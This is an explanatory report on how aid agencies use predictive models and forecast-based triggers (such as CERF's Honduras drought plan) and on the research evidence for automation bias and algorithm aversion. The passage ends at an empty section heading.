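# Over-reliance on predictive models in humanitarian decisions, and the lack of independent validation

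## How predictive models enter humanitarian decisions

Aid agencies, governments and donors use predictive models to judge where hunger, drought, flooding, conflict or disease will strike and when to release money. This practice, called predictive analytics, uses data and a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate a future or unobserved outcome, such as next season's hunger in a district. In machine learning, a computer derives the model's rules from past examples. An official may weigh the model's output against other information, or the output may trigger a payment directly under terms the parties agreed beforehand.

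Using predictive models in humanitarian decisions is a young practice. When the Centre for Humanitarian Data (2019), part of the UN's humanitarian office OCHA, made predictive analytics a core part of its work, it called the field "still an exploratory space", especially for models that trigger financing. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, a pool of donor money for crises, increased its commitments to forecast-based plans from about $48 million in 2020 to $124.7 million by November 2025, and paid out $147 million in 15 countries over that period, according to CERF (2025). During the strong El Niño of 2026, the periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall across the tropics, agencies had activated five of 29 plans by June, according to OCHA's *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026). In October the UN released more than $50 million in emergency funding, hoping to reach people before the severe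 weather did, as reported in Arete News' *U.N. releases $50M as extreme El Niño threatens 50M with hunger* (2026).

### One forecast, from rainfall to cash

On 5 March 2026 a rainfall forecast for Honduras fell below a pre-agreed value, and $4 million of CERF money became available for a drought that had not yet begun.

The forecast came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental weather institute. Its seasonal system, SEAS5, uses observations of the ocean and atmosphere, many of them from satellites, to simulate the coming months many times from slightly different initial conditions. The simulations produce one large table listing the possible rainfall for each cell of a map.

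A program at the Centre for Humanitarian Data reduces that table to one number. It averages the simulations, averages again over the area where agencies plan to work, and adds up the months of the growing season, according to the Centre's *Trigger Mechanism for Anticipatory Action in the Central American Dry Corridor (CADC)* (2025). For the Primera, the first season for maize and beans, those months are May to August. ECMWF publishes its forecast on the fifth of each month. In the monitoring months, the program compares the new figure with the trigger, which is the pre-agreed forecast value at which the money goes out, and e-mails the result to the agencies.

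For 2025 the Centre set the trigger at the value that separated the driest quarter of the seasonal forecasts for 1981 to 2022 from the rest, so any single monthly check would cross it about once in four years. The Centre calculated a separate value for each month of issue because forecasts made further ahead had been systematically drier. Because there are several checks a year, the chance of at least one activation in a year is well above one in four. For 2026 OCHA reset the values to give an activation about once in three years (1 in 2.92), according to its *Honduras* (2026).

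The trigger is therefore based on how dry a forecast is compared with earlier forecasts, and isn't tied to any particular number of hungry people. The Centre wrote in 2025 that it had no data on drought impacts in the region and had relied mainly on how often past forecasts would have crossed each threshold. For 2026, OCHA also compared candidate thresholds with recorded drought disasters.

The $4 million went to four UN agencies working in five municipalities, to protect up to 65,000 people, according to OCHA's *Getting ahead of drought in the Dry Corridor* (2026). The agencies planned to hand out seeds, fertiliser and livestock feed, repair water systems and screen children for malnutrition. The World Food Programme put its $1.6 million share into cash transfers and early warnings for about 36,000 people, according to its *Anticipatory Action Activation Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras,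 and Nicaragua* (2026).

Anticipatory action is aid released before a forecast shock does its damage, under a plan agreed in advance. The case for it is mostly about timing. Drought-tolerant seed, for example, helps a farmer who has not yet planted but is of little use to one whose crop has already failed. Plans of the kind CERF supports each have a trigger, a list of agreed activities, money set aside and arrangements for learning from the result. They are meant for shocks severe enough to occur only every three to five years, not for ordinary seasonal hardship.

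The dry season arrived as expected. Honduran meteorologists recorded rainfall deficits above 50% in parts of the centre and south in May, and the government declared a red alert in 75 municipalities on 18 August, according to IFRC's *Honduras Drought Assessment 2026* (2026), a funding document of the international Red Cross federation. Both departments in the UN plan were among those on red alert. The government's preliminary estimate was that about one million people were affected, many times the number the plan could cover.

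The trigger deserves some credit, but one success is weak evidence. A trigger that fires in one year out of three will sometimes precede a drought by luck, and in March US government forecasters already put the chance of El Niño emerging by the summer at 62%. A correct rainfall forecast also does not establish that the aid worked. In late August the IFRC still found large gaps in information on the scale and location of needs.

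### Automatic triggers and analysts' judgement

The plan for Honduras is near the automated end of the range. The UN's senior official in the country can suspend an activation in exceptional cases, but the default is to release the money. Storms allow even less time. In October 2025, CERF activated its plan for Cuba within four minutes of the forecast for Hurricane Melissa meeting the thresholds.

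Other drought plans have people check the forecast before money is released. In Chad, the trigger required that at least 20% of the monitored area be likely to fall within the driest 15% of the historical record, and an updated forecast put the share as high as 72.2%. The Centre for Humanitarian Data validated the figures and the agencies consulted national authorities before activating the plan in early May 2026, according to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Chad* (2026). In Mauritania, a government-led working group must approve the national weather office's forecast before any money is released, according to Anticipation Hub's *Mauritania activates its anticipatory action framework for drought*.

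Flood triggers are easy to automate because a river's flow is a single measurable quantity. According to CERF, the trigger for the Benue River in Nigeria is a forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at one point from GloFAS, a European flood model, or at least 1,195 at another point from Google's model. Accepting either forecast protects the plan if one data source goes down, but it also means that an error in either model can cause a false alarm. The GloFAS forecast reached its threshold in September 2025, and CERF released $5 million.

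The trigger for an epidemic may contain no forecast of the disease. The cholera plan in the Democratic Republic of the Congo activates when suspected cases, deaths or incidence in a health zone exceed set values over three weeks. It uses health workers' counts of people already ill instead of a prediction of how many more will fall ill. The plan activated three times in 2025, at $750,000 each time.

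Conflict and displacement forecasts have a looser connection to money. *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) points to the Conflict Alert System of ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world. The system's predictions are automated, but CERF's plans cover climate shocks and disease outbreaks, so someone must decide to act on a conflict forecast before any of that money moves. On displacement, a UN initiative called Disha uses AI to analyse anonymised mobile phone data and spot mass movements during disasters, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). This analysis estimates where people have already gone, and relief staff decide how to respond.

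Predicting food insecurity is the broadest of these uses. Food insecurity is also the hardest outcome to reduce to one number, because hunger depends on many things at once, including rain, food prices, wages, and fighting that closes roads or markets. Agencies report it on a common scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and catastrophe or famine. Analysts classify both areas and groups of people. They generally assign an area the worst phase that at least a fifth of its population has reached, so a district in Phase 2 can contain families in Phase 4.

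In March 2026, for example, most of Honduras was in Phase 2, while a growing share of poor households in the southwestern Dry Corridor had fallen into Phase 3, according to ReliefWeb's *Honduras* (2026). These households had run out of stored food unusually early and were starting to sell livestock and other productive assets. The IPC analysis put 95,000 people in Phase 4 for April to July, as cited in ACT Alliance's *Honduras Nota de alerta inseguridad alimentaria y sequia julio 2026* (2026).

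*AI and Global Food Security*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the World Food Programme's HungerMap LIVE has piloted a machine-learning model in four countries to predict food consumption over 60 days. The model combines data on food, farming, climate, conflict and the economy.

The best-known system, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), works differently. The US government's aid agency set it up in 1985, and governments and international bodies routinely use its reports to plan aid, according to *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024). The US government has since shut the network and reopened it, as Bouscaren reported in *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). FEWS NET's analysts collect evidence on rainfall, prices and livelihoods, some of it produced by models. They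 write down assumptions about the coming months and work out how these would affect poor households' food and income. Then they choose the most likely scenario and assign it an IPC phase, according to FEWS NET's account of the method. They also list events that could change the outcome.

FEWS NET's scenarios rely mainly on structured human judgement. FEWS NET says the structure reduces reliance on expert opinion and on overly simple projections, and it may. But a scenario written by analysts is still a forecast, and the tests that apply to a computer's forecast also apply to it.

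### Accuracy, recall and precision

Accuracy, the share of a model's answers that are correct, is the most familiar measure of performance, but it is nearly useless for crisis prediction because crises are rare. If 50 of 1,000 district-seasons (one district in one season) turn into crises, a model that never issues a warning is 95% accurate, even though it misses every district that needed help.

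Now take a model that issues 100 warnings:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 60 false alarms | 100 |
| No warning | 10 misses | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This model is correct 930 times (40 plus 890), so its accuracy is 93%, lower than that of the model that never warns. A false alarm is a predicted crisis that does not happen, and a miss is a crisis that the model did not predict. Recall is the share of actual crises that the model predicted, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, which is 40 out of 100, or 40%.

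Neither recall nor precision means much alone. Warning about every district in every season would give 100% recall, but only 5% precision. Lowering the threshold at which a model warns usually catches more crises but raises more false alarms, and raising the threshold does the reverse. A "false alarm rate" can mean either the share of warnings that were false or the share of quiet district-seasons that received a warning. In this example, the first is 60% and the second is about 6%. Both are accurate, but a developer selling the model has an incentive to report the lower figure, so readers should check which denominator was used.

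Some plans include a safeguard against events that forecasts miss. Haiti's storm plan activates on forecasts of wind and rain, but CERF added another trigger for storms whose severity the forecasts fail to capture. This trigger uses observed winds and rainfall already measured by satellite, so aid arrives later than it would have with a good forecast.

### Probabilities and the cost of acting

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. These probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 district-seasons a 30% chance of crisis, about 30 of them should have one. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. A model that assigned a 5% chance to each of the 1,000 district-seasons above would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a relief planner decide where to send aid.

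Calibration is harder to check when forecasters use words. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine Guidance* (2023) defines four grades for the likelihood of a famine scenario: low, moderate, high and very high. Analysts warn of a risk of famine when there is a credible alternative scenario of moderate likelihood. But "moderate" has no number attached, so nobody can check whether famine followed as often as it should have. The Honduran trigger has a related limitation. The program averages the simulations to get an amount of rain in millimetres, which discards their spread, so readers can't tell how likely a drought is.

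A probability matters because it tells a decision-maker whether acting is worth the price. The standard guide is the cost-loss rule. Suppose that acting early costs an amount *C*, whether or not the crisis comes, and that if the crisis does come, acting early avoids a loss *L*. With a crisis probability *p*, the expected benefit of acting is *p* × *L*. Acting pays when that exceeds *C*, in other words when

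*p* > *C* / *L*

If acting costs $1 million and would avoid a loss of $4 million, the threshold for acting is a probability of 25%. At 40%, the expected saving is $1.6 million, which exceeds the cost. At 10%, it is only $400,000, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

On the same figures, an agency that acted on all 100 warnings would spend $100 million and still suffer $40 million in avoidable losses from the ten misses, for a total of $140 million. An agency that relied on the model that never warns would spend nothing and suffer $200 million in avoidable losses. The less accurate model is therefore worth $60 million more, even though most of its warnings are wrong. Acting everywhere, every season, would cost $1 billion.

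A false alarm therefore doesn't prove that the decision to act was bad. With a threshold of 25%, an agency that follows the rule correctly can expect to act on many predicted crises that never happen. Some of the money may do good anyway. CERF gives the example of solar power for boreholes, which also supplies water in later droughts. Such benefits reduce the true cost of acting and so lower the threshold.

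The rule depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and the avoidable loss is usually a rough estimate. CERF cites a figure from the UN's food and agriculture agency of up to seven dollars of benefit for each dollar spent on anticipatory action. If that were the loss avoided when a crisis does arrive, the threshold would drop to about 14%, but seven dollars is the upper limit, and a smaller benefit would mean a higher threshold. The rule also assumes that the agency can afford every action that passes the test, which few agencies can.

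Above all, the rule assumes that the probability is right. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of crisis when crises follow only 15% of the time. With the costs above, the agency will act, and each time it will spend $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $600,000. If the model gives 20% when the true frequency is 40%, the agency will not act and will forgo an expected $1.6 million in avoided losses. In both cases, staff could apply the rule correctly and still make the wrong decision because they trusted the probability, and the model's output would not show them the error.

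Over-reliance means following a model more than its demonstrated accuracy for the task justifies, whatever the cause. But humanitarian agencies can rarely wait for certainty, and people would also die if agencies never acted on imperfect forecasts. The difficulty is deciding when trust in a model's output is excessive, and how anyone would know.

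## Automation bias and the evidence for it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it against other available information. It is one cause of over-reliance. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1990s, starting with aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring, and later moving to hospitals. Very little of this research involves aid workers or hunger forecasts, so the findings may not fully apply to humanitarian decisions.

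Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. For example, an agency may send food to a district because a model predicts a crisis, even though market reports already on file show that prices are falling. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Field staff may report that families are selling their livestock, but nobody follows up because the district is not on the model's list.

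PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an error of commission in a hospital. The order was for Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, but someone in the pharmacy accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system. The nurse noticed that the drug cabinet's display did not match the handwritten entry in the medication record, but followed the display.

### What automation bias is not

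Someone who follows a model because they know its record and know that it beats the alternatives has good reason to rely on it. This is not automation bias, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system. An operator who stops checking the gauges is complacent even if the system works perfectly and no harm results. Complacency overlaps considerably with automation bias, but it is seen in where a person looks rather than in what they decide. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), traced both to how people divide their attention, and argued that complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for that attention.

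Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen, whatever its source. For example, an analyst who would have put the chance of a crisis at 20% might see a model's figure of 40% and settle on 35%, even after checking all the available evidence. A colleague's guess of 40% might have had the same effect. To separate anchoring from a bias towards machines, an experimenter has to give people the same advice from a human and from a computer, and many studies of automation bias don't make this comparison.

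*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, as the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. People may do this even when they have clear evidence that the tool is more accurate than they are. Others distrust a tool before it has made any mistake, which *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) calls automation-distrust bias. In humanitarian work, either attitude could lead an agency to ignore a good warning.

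### An officer follows the better model, and it is wrong

Suppose a food-security officer uses a model that assigns the right IPC phase to 80 districts in 100, while the officer's unaided judgement is right for 70. For one district, the officer follows the model without checking further, and the model is wrong. Is this automation bias or good practice?

The outcome of a decision can't show whether following the model was automation bias. If always following the model produces 20 errors across 100 districts and never following it produces 30, then following it is sensible even though it will sometimes lead to bad results.

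Researchers also define automation bias in ways that lead to different conclusions about the officer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) counts it as bias when people rely on an AI decision aid more than its reliability warrants, which is closer to the general meaning of over-reliance. By that definition, the officer showed no automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a NASA research project, looks instead at how the person reached the decision. It defines an error of commission as following an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite contrary signs. Whether the officer made such an error depends on what other information was available and whether it was worth checking.

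Some arithmetic helps here. A check catches some of the model's errors, but it can also lead the officer to throw out a correct output. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability *e*, that a check catches a share *d* of the wrong outputs, and that it overturns a share *f* of the correct ones. If the officer always puts the right answer in place of a wrong output, then checking reduces the number of errors when

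*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If a model is wrong in 20 of 100 districts, an officer who catches half of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct outputs removes ten errors and adds four, which reduces the total from 20 to 14. If the officer overturns 15% of the correct outputs instead, the check still removes ten errors but adds twelve, and the total rises to 22. Accepting the model's outputs unchecked would then have produced fewer errors and saved the time spent checking.

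Following the better model is good practice when the officer has no independent information, or only information that misleads about as often as it helps. It is bias when good evidence against the model's prediction is available and the officer doesn't look at it or dismisses it without a reason, even if the prediction turns out to be right.

The model is also only "usually better" on average, and the officer is deciding about one district. The officer may know that fighting closed the only road yesterday, after the model's data were collected. A model that is more accurate than the officer over a hundred districts can be less accurate for that one. The best argument for checking even a superior model is that the officer can recognize such a district. The example also assumes that somebody has measured the 80%.

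### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. Skitka's NASA report gives the design and results of what appears to be the same study. Eighty undergraduates each worked alone on a simplified computer flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up, which took most of their attention, while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button when the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red.

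Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. There were 100 events over eight runs, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always right.

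Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. The evidence against each instruction was on the same screen, and the students knew that this evidence was perfectly reliable. By the previous section's test, this is about as clear a case of bias as an experimenter could build, because checking the evidence would have caught every error without overturning any correct advice.

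The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but the overall scores in the NASA report show the opposite. Aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and unaided students to 83.68. Both can be true because the aid's effect depended on whether it was right. On the 88 events where it was right, aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and unaided students 71.85. On the other twelve, aided students averaged about six fewer correct responses than unaided students.

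Those figures imply that, if the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being worth having once it failed on roughly one event in five. They might well have trusted a worse aid less, and they were students earning course credit, with no passengers at risk. But the calculation shows why a finding of automation bias is not a reason to switch a system off, and why users need to know its failure rate.

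### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with suggestions from an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. Checking a hunger forecast can take a week of driving and household interviews, whereas a check in the simulator took one glance.

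Limited attention is a separate matter, because a person busy with something else can fail to make even an easy check. Skitka tested this by removing the joystick task. Seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble and chose which engine to shut down when the computer indicated a fault in one and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. Each student made 18 such choices and was told every time how reliable both sources were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, nearly everyone followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges.

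In the engine study, the bias disappeared on average once the contrary evidence was in plain view. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than looked and discounted them. This cannot explain every case, because other experiments have found people who look at contrary information and discount it, as the nurse did, and people who look straight at it without taking it in. Some individuals in the engine study also consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges, and the two groups cancelled out.

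People may also defer to the machine because they believe it is better than they are. In the simulator, students who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.59), while those who rated its instructions as less accurate committed fewer errors. In the annotation experiment, people with a favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections. But the students as a group underrated the aid, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. An inflated opinion of the aid therefore cannot explain why they followed it against gauges they knew to be perfect.

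Diffused responsibility had the strongest correlation with errors of commission, at 0.66. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map were the most likely to follow its wrong advice. This finding comes from a questionnaire that 39 people answered afterwards, and some may have been excusing errors they had noticed. Skitka then ran the task again with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs who shared the monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals, perhaps because each person could leave the checking to their partner as well as to the aid.

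Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias mainly through attention and treat other factors as conditions that make it better or worse. They concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If that holds elsewhere, reliance that was reasonable at first can gradually weaken the skill that made checking worthwhile.

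### Doctors and wrong advice

Most of the evidence since then comes from medicine, because hospitals use decision aids heavily and experimenters can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other work with computers, and found that wrong advice from a clinical system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, according to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2026). This increase is relative, so a doctor who would have made 20 errors in 100 such cases without the system would make about 25 with it.

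According to PSQH, the same review found that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions in favour of wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time. This is a more direct measure of automation bias than most, because it counts only people who had the right answer and gave it up.

Some later experiments have produced far larger numbers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, gives the clearest estimate as that of Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. For the first ten mammograms the suggestion was always right, to establish trust. For the next 40 it was wrong 12 times. The share of mammograms they graded correctly was as follows:

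| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop of 37 to 60 percentage points compares scores with wrong suggestions to scores with correct ones, and correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. Measuring the harm alone would require figures for the same radiologists reading unaided. According to the review, the system was also simulated, so the experiment measured how readers respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool they had used for months.

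A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals included a baseline without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which cites the study, reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. It also reports that correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, which must refer to the odds, since a probability can only rise tenfold from 10% or less. The people AI helps most may also be the most easily misled by it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a Taiwanese study, in which the most junior readers gained most from AI, alongside the mammography experiment, in which the least experienced were the most easily misled.

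Warnings about a system do not always prevent over-reliance either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. According to the review, nobody has run such an experiment on ultrasound, so applying the results there is an extrapolation. Famine forecasting is even less like reading X-rays than ultrasound is, so applying the results to it requires more caution.

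The newest trials use large language models, whose fluent text might make them harder to doubt. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately hard cases. They randomly assigned each consultation to take place with or without an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

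In the consultations without AI support, the experimenters kept the assistant running out of the doctors' sight. When it was wrong, the doctors reached the same wrong answer by themselves 38.8% of the time. When they could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. Without this comparison, the study might have reported that doctors followed bad advice in more than half of cases, although most of those doctors might have made the same mistake anyway. Only the difference of 17 points could be automation bias, and even that is uncertain (P = 0.09, with an odds ratio anywhere from 0.89 to 5.19). Thirteen doctors are too few to settle it. One of the listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason to want a replication, though the team published its data and code.

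*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial, tested whether doctors trained in AI are still vulnerable to automation bias when they can choose whether to consult the model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports significant automation bias in what appears to be this trial. The trial has the same weakness as the mammography experiment. Its comparison group received error-free AI advice, so the difference between the groups reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

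### People who overrode the machine

The best evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes comes from real decisions. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call, to help them decide which families to investigate. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the screen had sometimes displayed the wrong score.

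De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool arrived. The workers clearly took notice of the tool, investigating 58% of the cases in the top-risk group before it arrived and 71% afterwards. But they did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of all the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault.

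Workers were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They had little way of knowing about the fault, but they had the call and the county's records, which still showed the correct history for each family. Most had also learned the job before the score existed.

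This fits what Skitka found with the two engines. The workers had the contrary evidence in front of them, consulting it was part of their routine, and they made correspondingly fewer errors of omission. The case is limited as proof because nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, many of them were only slightly off, and a family with a wrongly high score may have deserved a visit for other reasons. The 57% figure is also not far below 66%, so a sceptic could say that the label still had most of its effect when it was wrong.

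People can also give a model too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work either with access to a language model or with conventional resources. Access made no significant difference to their diagnostic reasoning, yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians with access under-relied on the model, whether because they distrusted it or because they did not know how to question it.

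A third possibility is that people follow algorithmic advice when it matches stereotypes they already hold, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). In their experiments in the Netherlands, people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. They followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a group stereotype. This pattern did not appear among the civil servants in the last experiment, who took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. The evidence for selective adherence among officials is therefore weaker than the idea's popularity suggests, but aid agencies have reason to watch for it, because staff who already think a region exaggerates its needs may find a reassuring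 forecast easy to believe.

### How far the effect reaches

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether the aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time.

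That figure measures reliance rather than error, because it counts switches towards both good and bad advice. It also includes people whose first answer already agreed with the recommendation and who had nothing to change. Reliance varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with a little, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge leading to overconfidence. People switched more often for a human adviser than for an AI when both had "extensive testing and training", but more often for the AI when both were still in training.

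Differences of five or ten points between groups of people are small compared with the differences between situations. Students in Skitka's simulator followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions, but similar students showed no average bias at a desk with the reliabilities written down. Bengio and colleagues take a similar view, that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A single figure for the effect is therefore of limited use. Goddard's 26% is the most defensible figure for clinical advice because it pools many studies, but it averages over conditions that matter more than the average itself. The collapses in the mammography experiment are better read as an example of what can happen when experimenters build trust and then break it.

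De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where a true answer exists at the time and a person could in principle find it. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used prediction tasks, such as forecasting sales or whether a defendant will be rearrested, where everyone is bound to be wrong some of the time. Humanitarian forecasts are also predictions, so no one can check them against a correct answer when they are made, and the outcome may not be known for months.

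On that evidence, aversion might be the greater danger. A useful model of rare crises can be wrong in most of its warnings, as in the earlier example, where 60 of 100 were false alarms, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore the model. But the conditions that favour automation bias are also present. Checking is slow and expensive, and the person reading the forecast has other work to do. False alarms are also much easier to see than misses, so an agency could grow sceptical of a model's warnings while still treating the absence of a warning as reassurance. It would then both ignore good warnings and make errors of omission.

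## Why aid organisations may lean too heavily on forecasts

The case that aid organisations over-rely on forecasts rests mostly on the conditions they work in, not on a count of decisions that went wrong. It has five premises:

1. Aid officials make urgent decisions and have little time to check a forecast.
2. They have little other information to check it against.
3. Forecasts look more precise than they are.
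4. Most staff who use a model cannot inspect how it works.
5. Budgets are shrinking, and running a model costs less than sending people to find out.

If all five premises hold, staff will often accept a forecast unchecked. This may still be the best choice for an official with no time and no other source, provided the model is accurate enough. The argument for over-reliance therefore needs a sixth premise, that nobody has shown the model to be as accurate as its users assume. Whether that is true varies by model, and evidence about officials' working conditions can't settle it.

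### Urgency, and an epidemic that experts misread

The closest evidence on urgency comes from a three-stage experiment in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022). In January 2020 the researchers brought 24 people together in The Hague. Eleven were experienced crisis analysts and ten were experienced decision-makers, from organisations such as the Red Cross, MapAction, World Vision and the US State Department. The other three were students, included because real response teams also have to take in newcomers.

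The participants worked in three groups, each responsible for one fictional country with an epidemic. The researchers adapted the data from records of the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa and built two faults into the adapted data.

For one fault, the researchers split the figures for the district with the most infections in each country, so that each analyst received only a single month. In one country this district had 310 cases over four months, against 240 in the next worst. An analyst with only the first month saw five cases, the fewest of any district. Even an analyst with the fourth month saw 160, which would have ranked the district fifth. The group could find the true total only by merging its files.

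The other fault was missing data on hospital beds. One analyst in each group had the number of beds at each facility, and the rest had an empty column. This was realistic, since bed numbers were incomplete for 58% of entries in the original Ebola data.

The analysts first had two and a half hours to prepare maps, tables and graphs. All three groups noticed that their infection figures differed, and one noticed early and told the others, but none corrected the figures. One analyst responded by putting a single incomplete file in a shared folder, and everyone else worked from it, which ended the disagreement but kept the error. No group noticed the problem with the bed numbers. Near the end, one analyst said there was no point in starting data analysis in the last 20 minutes because the report had to be ready.

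The decision-makers then joined, and each group had an hour to place a limited number of ten-bed treatment centres. One decision-maker asked whether the figures were trustworthy, and an analyst replied that members of the group had different datasets, but nobody then merged them. Another decision-maker said, "You have to make decisions on very little data. Indecision kills." All three groups placed their centres using the incomplete counts.

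In the last stage, participants read one-sentence summaries of ten new datasets, five supporting their choice of priority district and five opposing it. They could request as many of the datasets as they liked. The 17 people in the analysis requested an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones (p = 0.011). This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that agrees with one's existing beliefs.

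The experiment studied biased data and confirmation bias. It did not test deference to a machine, since participants used their own spreadsheets and had no model or automated advice. But they found a fault in their information, discussed it openly and used the faulty figures anyway, so telling staff that a forecasting model has limits may not change how they use its output.

Paulus and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to time pressure. That fits what they observed, but they studied only three groups, and all three were under time pressure, so they had no unhurried group for comparison.

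Experience seems to reduce bias but not remove it. *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of online tasks completed by 460 members of the public, 50 government and non-profit workers and 21 crisis experts. The experts were the least biased group, but they were still significantly affected by anchoring and by framing, which means choosing differently when the same outcomes are worded differently. They also rated themselves as less biased than other people. Officials who believe that only their colleagues defer to forecasts have little reason to welcome a rule that requires everyone to check them.

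The study does not report confirmation bias in experts, although the practitioners in The Hague showed it. With only 21 experts, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Some crises leave more time than others to check a forecast. Planners may have only hours before a hurricane, but FEWS NET's hunger forecasts look six to nine months ahead, which is long enough for someone to check them. When nobody does, a shortage of staff or money, or an internal deadline, is a more likely reason than the speed of the crisis.

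### Less information to check a forecast against

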